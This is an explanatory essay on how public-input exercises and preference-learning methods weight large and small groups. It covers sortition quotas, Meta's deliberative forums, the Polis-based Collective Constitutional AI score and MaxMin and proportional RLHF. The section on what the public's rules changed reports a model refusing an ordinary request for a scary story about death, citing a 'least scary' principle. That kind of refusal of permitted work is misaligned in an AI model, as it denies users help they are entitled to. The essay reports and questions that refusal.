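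### From invitation to draw

Belgium used a common method of selection by lot with quotas:

1. The organisers sent 16,200 invitations to randomly chosen addresses, spread across the regions roughly by population. Half went to people in less favourable economic circumstances, because such people are less likely to accept.
2. About 1,170 people volunteered, a little over 7 per cent.
3. The organisers set targets for language, region, age, sex, economic situation and other traits.
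4. They drew 60 of the volunteers by lot in a way that kept the panel close to those targets.

The second step skews the pool, especially when membership is demanding. The EPFL AI Center, which ran a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025, sought as diverse and representative a panel as it could get for four full days of in-person meetings. In Belgium, even with the extra letters to poorer households, people with a higher education made up 47 per cent of the panel, against a target of 41 per cent.

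*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) gives an example in which quotas require a panel of 100 to have between 20 and 23 members with a college degree and exactly 50 women. A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas.

In the simplest form of the draw, organisers would pick the required number of volunteers at random, check them against every quota, and start again if any quota was not met. Every valid panel would then have the same chance of being chosen. This would take far too long in practice, but de Azevedo and Gölz have written a program that gives the same result faster. It worked for 78 of the 86 real lotteries they tried. Many organisers already use software designed instead to make each volunteer's chance of selection as equal as possible.

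The choice of software can affect how well a panel represents groups that have no quota. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, their program was more likely than the existing software to pick a panel that met the removed quotas by chance. The existing software chooses among relatively few panels, so it may never give some groups their proportional share.

### Why quotas can conflict

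Quotas for many traits can be impossible to satisfy together even when each is easy to satisfy alone. Suppose a panel of two needs one woman, one person under 40 and one city resident, and four people volunteer:

- Ana is a woman under 40 from the country.
- Beth is a woman over 40 from the city.
- Carl is a man under 40 from the city.
- Dan is a man over 40 from the country.

Each of the six possible pairs satisfies two quotas and breaks the third, even though two of the four volunteers fit each description. Ana and Beth are both women, for example, and Ana and Dan both live in the country. The organisers must either drop a quota or find another volunteer, such as a man over 40 from the city, who could join Ana.

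Such conflicts are more likely when the pool is small or the quotas cover many traits. De Azevedo and Gölz note that checking whether a valid panel exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Organisers can usually do it by computer because they have only a few dozen quotas, and they can widen a quota's range if no panel fits.

Quotas for single traits also don't guarantee seats for combinations of traits. A panel could have the right number of women and of Brussels residents without including any women from Brussels, and there are too many combinations to reserve a seat for each. The Belgian panel missed some of its single-trait targets too. Brussels was due 11 per cent of the seats, or six or seven members, but got four.

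### Equal chances for each person

If everyone invited accepts, organisers can control how many members come from each group and still give each person the same chance of being selected. They divide the population into separate groups, or strata, give each its proportional share of the seats, and draw at random within each one. In a town with one group of 600 people and another of 400, a panel of ten would take six from the first and four from the second, giving everyone a 1 per cent chance.

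A group's proportional share of seats may not be a whole number. In *No Stratification Without Representation* (2019), Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia give the example of Ireland's 99-citizen assembly, where women were due 50.66 seats. If the organisers always gave women 51 seats, each woman would have a slightly better chance of selection than each man. Instead, they can use a lottery that gives women 51 seats with a probability of 66 per cent and 50 seats otherwise. Women then get 50.66 seats on average, and everyone has an equal chance. Without controlling for gender at all, about 15 per cent of random draws would have produced 45 women or fewer.

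Controlling the numbers of men and women could in theory make other groups' numbers less reliable. Benadè and colleagues prove that, with their way of rounding, this effect is negligible even in the worst case. Controlling for gender often makes other groups' numbers more reliable, because men and women tend to hold different opinions on some subjects.

But most people decline. Suppose organisers invite 4,000 graduates and 6,000 other people, the same proportions as in the population, to fill 100 seats:

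| | Invited | Volunteers | Seats | A volunteer's chance | An invited person's average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 4,000 | 700 | 40 | 5.7% | 1% |
| Others | 6,000 | 300 | 60 | 20% | 1% |

Among the volunteers, a non-graduate is 3.5 times as likely to get a seat as a graduate. Correcting a skewed pool makes it mathematically impossible to give all its members exactly equal chances (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025, *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*). Among everyone invited, though, both groups have the same average chance. This equality seems more important, since the panel is meant to represent the public, not just volunteers. The correction still can't show whether the 300 non-graduates who volunteered think like the 5,700 who did not.

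People also drop out, as three of the 60 did in Belgium. Dropouts matter most to very small groups, because a group with one panel member loses all its representation if that person leaves. Organisers can keep substitutes ready or choose a slightly larger panel. Gambhir and colleagues designed a way to choose the original members that keeps the panel close to its quotas even if an unlucky combination of people leaves.

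### Taking turns across several panels

A group with 1 per cent of the population is due 0.4 of a seat on a panel of 40, and ordinary rounding leaves it with none. If one panel follows another, however, the fractions add up. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, propose treating a series of panels as one growing panel, so that a small group gets a seat once enough places have accumulated:

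| Panels so far | Total seats | Seats due to the group | Whole seats it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 160 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.0 | 2 |

Random rounding on each panel separately would also give the group an average of two seats across five panels, but the group would have no seat on any of the five about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). Under the proposal, large groups would keep their proportional share of every panel, and each person would have the same chance of serving at some point in the series.

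The method uses a measure of how different any two people are, based on traits the organisers choose, to find sets of similar people large enough to deserve a seat, so it does not need a list of named groups. Its guarantees are only approximate, because the person who fills the seat may be somewhat unlike the group. If both the individual panels and the running total must be representative, the proven guarantee becomes about four times weaker with each extra panel, but it does not weaken in this way if only the running total must be representative. These are worst-case limits, and actual panels could do much better.

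A harder problem is that different panels may discuss different subjects. If the first panel decides whether an AI model may draw a faith's founder, a seat on a third panel about AI in hospitals does little for the faith's followers. Rotation works best when all the panels return to the same broad questions, as a permanent assembly might. Rotation would also leave the group with only one member at a time, unless the organisers put both seats on one panel in five.

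Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council with rotating panels since 2019, so the idea would fit an existing institution. AI developers could do something similar if they consulted the public every few months instead of holding an occasional large event.

### Forums in several countries

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run a series of online forums on AI with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The forums are Deliberative Polls, like the one in Omagh. Software manages the queue of speakers and prompts quiet members to talk, which may reduce gaps in speaking time like those Karpowitz and colleagues found in groups without a moderator.

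Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for the 2023 forum on chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports a target of 200 people in each country. Far more accepted than expected, and the forum had 414 participants from Spain, the least populous of the four countries, 402 from Germany, 393 from the United States and 336 from Brazil.

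Equal samples make sense if the aim is to report each country separately. A survey's precision depends mainly on how many people answer it, not on the size of the country. With 200 people, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If Meta had divided the planned 800 places by population, the United States would have had about 400 and Spain about 55. Spain's margin of error would then have been about 13 points.

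The countries' numbers raise a question of fairness only when somebody combines them. Chang and colleagues say their results should be read as four independent deliberations. After the forum, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact ranged from 54.4 per cent in the United States to 81.7 per cent in Brazil. Counting the countries equally gives an average of 68 per cent, and weighting them by population gives 65 per cent.

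The choice between equal weights and weights based on population matters more when one country is much larger than the rest. Meta held its 2024 forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to hear from people outside the richest countries, and reports 887 participants in total. India has more than three quarters of the five countries' combined population, so an average weighted by population would be close to the result for India alone. Equal weights would give South Africa, where people were much less positive about AI, a fifth of the total weight instead of about 3 per cent.

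In November 2025, a forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses had 319 participants in the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) and 261 in India (the Lab's Indian report). Relative to population, the United States had about five times as many participants as India. But the two groups met separately, so neither could outvote the other. The Indian discussions were held only in Hindi, which many Indians don't speak, and this may have narrowed representation more than the difference in numbers did.

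Another forum that month, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, involved Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as well as Meta. It had 503 participants from the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that people in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture to standard ones, and wanted agents to ask users about their preferences instead of guessing from location or language. If companies followed that advice, one country's majority would have to prevail over another's on fewer questions.

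Like Anthropic in an earlier public input exercise, OpenAI consulted individuals without forming a panel. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed.

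The respondents had no seats, but the form of the questions can affect how much each person counts. In a later post, OpenAI explains that people rated features of an answer from −10 to 10, with larger numbers showing that they cared more. If a developer added up such ratings, somebody who usually answered 10 would count five times as much as somebody who usually answered 2, even if both cared equally.

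### Extra members with smaller weights

Surveys can include more members of a small group than its population share would allow and then reduce the weight of each answer. Each person's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is the inverse of the representation ratio. If a 1 per cent group supplies 10 per cent of the respondents, each of its members gets a weight of 0.1. For a survey of 1,000 people, the effects are:

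| People from the 1% group | Weight of each | Weight of everyone else | Margin of error for the group | Effective sample for the whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (proportion) | 1 | 1 | 31 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 points | 917 |
| 500 (parity) | 0.02 | 1.98 | 4 points | 510 |

The effective sample is the size of an unweighted sample that would measure public opinion about as precisely as the weighted one. Including 100 people from the small group reduces it only slightly and makes it possible to say something useful about them. Parity reduces it by almost half, for a further gain that few surveys need.

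Suppose 80 per cent of the small group and 40 per cent of everyone else support a rule. With 100 members of the group in the sample, unweighted support is 44 per cent, and reweighting corrects it to 40.4 per cent. The organisers can publish that figure beside the group's own 80 per cent, so readers can see a disagreement that the total alone doesn't show.

Chang and colleagues weighted each country's sample to match its population. The polling firm adjusted the weights by age and sex, then by education, and repeated the adjustments until all the totals matched. Weights correct only for the traits used to calculate them, and these did not include chatbot use. About 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Non-users were generally more cautious about what chatbots should do, so if users were keener to volunteer, the weighted results would still have been too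 favourable to chatbots. The two groups' views generally moved closer during the forum, which would have reduced the error.

Reweighting also requires separate answers from each member. Stanford's forums collect them in private surveys, but the Belgian panel agreed on a single text, so nobody can reduce the influence of its 23 young members afterwards to match their share of the population. Organisers who want to overrepresent a group in discussion but not in the final result should therefore ask every member to answer the main questions individually, even if the panel also writes a joint report.

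It is safer to recruit too many members of a small group and reduce their weights than to recruit too few and increase their weights. If a group should have ten of a panel's 100 members but only two turn up, each must count five times, so two people's opinions represent a tenth of the public.

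## What happens when opinion groups count equally in writing a model's rules?

In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, asked about a thousand Americans to help write a chatbot's rules. They recruited participants roughly in proportion to the population, but in selecting the rules they gave two opinion groups equal weight regardless of size. They then trained a model on those rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues write in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that, to their knowledge, it was the first language model trained on principles from a public process of this kind.

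### From 1,127 statements to two opinion groups

A survey firm recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers could not set a target for race because the firm's tools didn't cover it. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because many people in trial runs without this condition had sent in off-topic statements. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so the condition excluded a large part of the public.

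Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own, but cannot reply to each other. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give this average as 34, which is the number of votes per statement.) CIP then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a set of principles could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements.

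Polis groups people by how they vote. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the steps:

1. The software records each vote as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree or 0 for pass, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together.
3. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five clusters, and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

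Here it found two groups. They disagreed, for example, about whether an AI should put the common good above individual preferences or individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither position became a rule.

Unlike the groups in Belgium and Lebanon, an opinion group needs no legal definition, because people's votes determine where they belong.

### How the score gives groups parity

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. For each group, they estimated the share of voters who agreed with the statement, and then multiplied the shares:

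score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement, because it counts as a vote but not as agreement. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70.

The organisers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution for Claude. This put the effective cut-off at 0.723, which therefore reflected the length of an existing document rather than a view about how much agreement is enough. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles.

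The formula does not include group size. Suppose one group has 90 per cent of the participants and agrees with a statement at a rate of 0.95, while the other has 10 per cent and agrees at 0.30. Overall agreement is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, so the statement does poorly. If the two groups swapped opinions, overall agreement would drop to 0.365, but the score would still be 0.285. The exercise therefore allocated seats proportionally but counted the opinion groups equally.

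Multiplying the shares gives the groups equal weight, but it also penalises low support in either group more than averaging would. Shares of 0.95 and 0.30 multiply to 0.285, while their average is 0.625. To reach a score of 0.723, a statement needs the support of 85 per cent of each group if both agree equally, or 72.3 per cent of one group if the other is unanimous. The double majority in Brussels requires only a little over half of each group. With the multiplied score, about 28 per cent of one group can block a statement, and if that group has a tenth of the participants, the blockers are less than 3 per cent of everyone.

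*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". Every statement above the cut-off had majority support, but that was far from sufficient. The score is meant to stop large groups from outvoting small ones. *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains that a single small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against the statement.

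This protects only groups that the software finds. Suppose again that a faith has 2 per cent of the population, but that its followers are spread evenly across both opinion groups. If all of them reject a statement and 88 per cent of everyone else accepts it, support is 86.2 per cent in each group. The score is 0.74 and the statement passes. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so we can't tell from their analysis whether anything like this happened.

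### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Public" model used the 75 new principles and the "Standard" model used the 58 that Anthropic had written.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. On most tests, the models performed about equally:

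| Test | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rating by human judges | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rating by human judges | 0 | 22 |

The ratings work like chess ratings. The Standard model's 22-point lead means judges would prefer its answer about 53 per cent of the time, and the lead was only just statistically significant.

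The clearest improvement was in social bias. Researchers asked the models questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, and checked whether the models relied on stereotypes. The Public model had a lower bias score in all nine categories, including religion, race, age and disability. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company's first account of the project, calls the difference "clear but small". The reduction was especially large for disability, perhaps because of the principle on accessibility.

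The two models had about the same political leaning, and both reflected liberal opinion better than conservative opinion. But the Public model's answers to survey questions matched those of every political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. It answered factual questions more directly, though. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the Standard model responded that it had no view.

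These results compare the public's rules with the company's, so they don't show the effect of counting the groups equally. Huang and colleagues did not train a third model on the statements with the highest overall support, which might have been quite similar to the ones chosen by equal counting. The median score of 0.70 means that about half of the statements had the support of at least 70 per cent of each group, so the groups disagreed little on many questions.

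One of the principles that passed was that the model should choose the "least scary" answer. When a researcher asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused and the Standard model wrote one. It is doubtful that 72 per cent of each group would have wanted that refusal. Participants voted on general statements without seeing examples of how a model would apply them. Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires.

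*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support in two large public discussions. It measured ambiguity by using language models to judge how differently people would apply each statement. So requiring support from every group may not favour vague statements, though a vague statement can still pass.

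Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects to the word "consensus" because, in her view, Polis detects a pattern in votes, while people reach consensus by talking. She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial because it could see no connection between the statements on which people supposedly agreed. The criticism is fair for this exercise, because members of an opinion group never meet and so can't bargain before giving their consent, as members of a language group in Brussels can.

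### Public input since 2023

Anthropic now uses a different constitution, a long document about the model's values and character, introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). People inside and outside the company contributed to it. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reported discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the discussions might inform the constitution, but it described no vote and no rule for weighing the groups. Such meetings can ensure that a small tradition is heard, but the company still decides how much each view counts.

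Anthropic has also consulted far more people than it did in 2023. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. The users had accepted an open invitation, so no country or opinion group had a set share of the participants.

CIP announced in 2023 that it would continue its "Alignment Assemblies", a series of public exercises on AI that included this one. A survey of the field, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), concludes that major developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own models should repeatedly draft, test and revise a constitution with public participation. A government that did this would have to decide each time how to count groups.

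### The same votes with a different list of groups

Suppose that 86 per cent of every group supports a statement, and the cut-off for passing is 0.723. With two groups, the statement scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and passes. If the software had found three groups, the same votes would give a score of 0.64, and the statement would fail.

| Number of groups | Score if 86% of each agrees | Support needed in each group to reach 0.723 |
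|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 93.7% |

In the 2023 exercise, a third group would also have lowered the cut-off, because the organisers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas. But the number of groups can change the ranking too. A statement that 95 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B support scores 0.76, ahead of the statement above at 0.74. If group B were split into two halves, each with 80 per cent support for the new statement, its score would fall to 0.61 and the other statement's to 0.64, reversing their order although nobody had changed a vote.

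Splitting a group cannot raise a statement's score. The share who agree in the less supportive part is no higher than in the whole group, and multiplying it by the other part's share cannot raise the result. Opponents of a statement therefore benefit from having more groups, and supporters from having fewer.

Merging groups can remove a minority's protection. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of people agreed at a rate of 0.95 and 10 per cent at a rate of 0.30. Suppose the larger group is really two groups, with 60 and 30 per cent of the participants. If the software finds all three groups, the score is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.27. If it merges the dissenting 10 per cent with the 30 per cent, the combined group's agreement rate is 0.79, the score is 0.95 × 0.79 = 0.75, and the statement passes.

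The choice between these lists is partly technical. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, writes in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect the groups, and that its method can find only limited kinds of patterns. It also warns that the score can vary significantly with the groups chosen. During a live discussion, the best number of groups can change from moment to moment, so Polis accepts a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row.

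Campaigners who understand the method could also try to influence it by voting alike on many statements to form their own cluster, much as voters in Brussels can make their votes count for more by voting for the other language group's lists. There is no sign that anyone did this in 2023, but people would have more reason to try if a company had promised to adopt the result.

### Why proportional weights are immune

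Polis shares this problem with any rule that gives groups equal weight. A group gains by splitting, because its two halves together count for twice as much as the whole did. If Belgium extended parity in the cabinet to its German-speaking community, less than 1 per cent of the population would get a third of the ministers. Belgium and Lebanon limit the problem by writing the list of groups into law, which makes the list stable but hard to correct.

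Under compromises between parity and proportion, a group can still gain weight by splitting, though less than under parity. A square-root rule, for example, gives a group of 40 a weight of 6.3. If it splits into two groups of 20, their combined weight is 8.9, a gain of 41 per cent.

When weights are proportional to population, a group gains nothing by splitting. If a group with 40 per cent of the population agrees at 0.80, it adds 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 to overall support. Split it into 30 per cent who agree at 0.90 and 10 per cent who agree at 0.50, and the parts add 0.27 + 0.05, also 0.32. Among weights that depend only on a group's size, only proportional ones have this property, because the weights of the parts must always add up to the weight of the whole. Adjusting the weights therefore can't protect parity from splitting; that requires keeping the list of groups fixed or changing how the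 score combines them.

### Possible repairs

The table applies five rules to the same votes. In the first column, groups A and B are equal in size and agree at 0.95 and 0.80. In the second, B is split into two halves that each agree at 0.80. The last column is the example with groups of 90 and 10 per cent.

| Rule | A and B | After B splits | 90 and 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (the Polis score) | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
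| Geometric average | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Geometric average weighted by size | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Lowest group's share | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary average weighted by size | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

**The geometric average** is the square root of the product for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on. A statement with 86 per cent support in every group scores 0.86 however many groups there are, and the old cut-off for two groups becomes 0.85. But each group still has equal weight, so a split still changes the result and can even raise the score. If group A had split instead of group B, the statement's score would have risen from 0.87 to 0.90.

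**Weighting the geometric average by size** means raising each group's share of agreement to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. Splitting a group into parts that think alike then has no effect on the score, although splitting it into parts that disagree still lowers it. However, groups no longer count equally. The dissenting 10 per cent reduce the score from 0.95 to 0.85, almost exactly the cut-off, but a group of 1 per cent with the same opinion would reduce it only to 0.94.

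**The lowest group's share** keeps the veto and is unaffected by splits between people who think alike. It discards information about the other groups, since a statement that gets 95 and 80 per cent ranks no higher than one that gets 80 and 80. It also makes the result depend on the group with the fewest voters. Even if all the votes in 2023 had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have averaged about 139 votes. A group with a tenth of the participants would have cast about 14 of those, with a margin of error of roughly 26 percentage points. If the groups were divided until each had one member, the rule would require unanimity.

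**The ordinary average weighted by size** is the share of all participants who agree. It stays the same however participants are divided into groups, but it doesn't protect a small group by giving it more weight than its share of participants.

For a list of general principles, the lowest group's share seems the best of these measures if the groups are large enough to measure, because it makes the purpose of equal counting clear. Organisers could publish it beside overall support, repeat the calculation with two, three, four and five groups, and immediately adopt only the statements that pass every time. The rest would need discussion, because whether they pass depends on the number of groups, which no participant chose. Huang and colleagues published the votes, so anyone can run this check on the 75 principles.

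## How do training methods weight the preferences of large and small groups?

The 2023 exercise counted opinion groups equally when it chose written principles. Preference learning also has to combine the judgements of different groups, but the group weights are often hidden in the method. Suppose that groups with 80 and 20 per cent of a model's users score three possible answers to a request from 0 to 10:

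| Answer | Larger group | Smaller group | Average, population weights | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Weighting the groups by population selects X, although the smaller group gets nothing from it. Weighting them equally selects Y. A rule that protects the worst-off group also selects Y, because Y's lower score is 6 and every other option has a score of 0 for one of the groups.

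A proportional lottery would produce X 80 per cent of the time and Z 20 per cent. The larger group would then average 8 points and the smaller group 2. The average across the population would be 6.8, the same as under Y, but Y divides the points far more evenly between the groups. The lottery would never produce Y because Y is nobody's favourite.

Y wins whenever the larger group's weight is between 36 and 67 per cent, so it does not require full parity. Penrose's square-root rule would give that group two thirds of the weight, and X and Y would then tie.

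### Why standard training is close to winner-takes-all

Standard preference learning uses comparisons rather than scores like these. Here, 80 per cent of people prefer X to Y, X to Z, and Y to Z. Assuming people always choose the answer they score higher, these comparisons would be the same if both groups scored Y at 9.9. Y would then have by far the best average, but training would still favour X.

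Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count if every pair counts equally. In a Borda count, each person gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. X averages 1.6 points, Y 1.0 and Z 0.4.

This does not always favour the majority, because the result depends partly on which answers the developer offers for comparison. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the winner. If the developer added four near-copies of Y that everyone liked slightly less than Y, Y would average 5.0 points and X 4.8.

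The next step of training turns a lead into near-certainty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. A number, β, sets the size of the penalty. For two answers, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that the model's final chance of giving an answer is proportional to

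(its starting chance) × *p*^(1/β),

where *p* is the share of people who prefer that answer. Typical values of β are between 0.01 and 0.1. Take only X and Z, and suppose the model was equally likely to give either. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of X are (0.8 ÷ 0.2)^10, or about a million to one. Even a 60–40 split would give the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that the effect can accumulate when a model acts as an agent, because the same preferences may lose at every step of a task. It can also accumulate across the features of one answer. If users split 80–20 on each of formality, length and tone, and the splits are independent, only 51 per cent are in the majority on all three.

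Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy. The penalty does two jobs, keeping the model close to its starting point and keeping its answers varied, so they give the second job its own setting, α. The final chance then becomes proportional to

(starting chance)^(β/α) × *p*^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives standard training. If α is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give X or Z, the trained model gives X 80 per cent of the time and Z 20 per cent.

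In practice, they found that the method worked best somewhere between these two settings, because quality fell as the answers became more varied. Errors in the data may be one reason. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to chance. If a fifth of raters choose a wrong answer by mistake, a proportional model will give that answer a fifth of the time, so proportionality makes sense only when raters' preferences really differ.

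Choosing a single winner can also discard an answer that most people accept. In the example, if a score of 6 counts as acceptable, 80 per cent of people accept X and everyone accepts Y, but training on comparisons still picks X. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that for 79 per cent of the prompts it studied, at least one losing response had met the same majority threshold as the winner.

### Correcting who the raters are

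A developer's training data might not weight groups by population, because the people who rate answers are often whoever was easiest to recruit. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply the methods of citizens' assemblies to this problem. One version draws a panel of raters by lot, with quotas, and trains only on their judgements. The other keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of being drawn. Both average each person's judgements, so comparing 500 pairs of answers gives a rater no more influence than comparing 50.

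Sana and colleagues set quotas for seven traits to match US adults, and the largest panel that could meet them had 145 members. They tested how well small models followed the 75 principles from the 2023 public exercise. Models trained on the panel ranked first, and those trained with weights did better than those trained on the raw data. However, the panel's members came from several countries, so it was not quite a sample of Americans.

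This correction gives each group its proper share of the input but does not change how training uses it. If 90 per cent of the raters came from the larger group, reweighting would restore the 80–20 split, and X would still win.

### Training for the worst-off group

An early attempt to protect small groups was Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues' *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). The method first sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a separate set of scores for each group. It places each rater in the group whose scores best predict their choices, refits the scores, and repeats this until the groups settle. It then looks for the behaviour π that maximises

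min over groups *u* of *F*ᵤ(π) − β × (distance from the starting model),

where *F*ᵤ(π) is the average score that group *u* gives the model's answers. At each step, the method finds the group that is doing worst and trains the model to please it.

If the model must always give the same answer, this rule picks Y. But a model can vary its answers, and the best mixture, ignoring the penalty, is Y ten times out of eleven and Z once. Both groups then average 6.36. This calculation does not use the groups' sizes.

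Chakraborty and colleagues first showed that a single set of scores can serve a minority badly. They had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the fitted scores predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the first group rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

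The trained models were then compared with the starting model for three pairs of groups. By the smaller group's standards, the MaxMin models gave a better answer than the starting model 56 to 60 per cent of the time, against 45 or 46 per cent for models trained on the ten-to-one data. The larger group also did slightly better under MaxMin.

The larger group lost nothing, which suggests that these tests contained good compromises. In another test, 80 per cent of raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. If there is no Y, the rule picks X or Z with equal probability, even when the smaller group is only 1 per cent of the population.

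The rule also depends on comparing one group's scores with another's. Preference data show only the differences between a group's own scores, so adding 5 to all of them would fit the data equally well but could change which group looks worst off. If groups report scores directly, they can exaggerate. For example, if the smaller group claims Y is worth only 4 to it, the best mixture gives Z 23 per cent of the time instead of 9. The smaller group's true average rises to 6.92, and the larger group's falls to 5.38.

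### Giving each favourite its share

Kim and colleagues aim for the proportional lottery instead. Their measure, much like the representation ratio for seats, divides the chance that a model gives an answer by the share of people who rank that answer first. A method's level of proportionality, α (different from the α in Slocum and colleagues' method), is the lowest of these ratios. Kim and colleagues require it to be above zero, and exact proportion gives a level of 1.

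Comparisons don't show how many people rank each answer first. The figures in the example would be identical if 60 per cent of people ranked the answers X, Y, Z, 20 per cent ranked them Y, X, Z, and 20 per cent ranked them Z, X, Y. The exact lottery would produce Y a fifth of the time in this case, but never in the original example, so no method that uses only the comparisons can match it in both.

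Kim and colleagues work with an upper limit. For each answer *i*, they take *u*ᵢ, its lowest share of support against any other answer. No more than this share of people can rank it first. The model then gives the answer with a chance of

*u*ᵢ ÷ (sum of all the *u*'s).

The limits are 0.8 for X and 0.2 each for Y and Z, so the model gives X 67 per cent of the time and Y and Z 17 per cent each. The level of proportionality is 0.67 ÷ 0.8, or 0.83. Y gets its share only because the data can't rule out that some people like it best, not because it is a good compromise. However, the smaller group can't raise Z above 20 per cent by misreporting its preferences.

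A further setting multiplies each *u* by *e*^(β*u*), where β now controls how strongly the method favours the majority. Kim and colleagues tested the range on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is the chance that people prefer the recommended film to one chosen at random:

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| Nash learning, which seeks recommendations that no others can beat | 0.77 | 0 |
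| Kim and colleagues, most proportional setting | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Kim and colleagues, most majoritarian setting | 0.78 | 0 |

At the most proportional setting, each film's share of appearances was at least 49 per cent of its share of first choices. The loss in win rate was large, considering that picking films at random would have given a win rate of 0.50.

With language models, the loss in win rate varied widely. In a test with simulated raters who had favourite colours, proportionality rose only from 0 under a standard method to 0.09, while the win rate, now measured against the original model, fell from 0.86 to 0.62. When Kim and colleagues simulated groups of 80 and 20 per cent who wanted friendly or unfriendly answers, proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50 and the win rate fell by less than one percentage point. When the groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted, proportionality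 rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The figures for friendliness and expertise are less precise because another model judged which group each answer suited.

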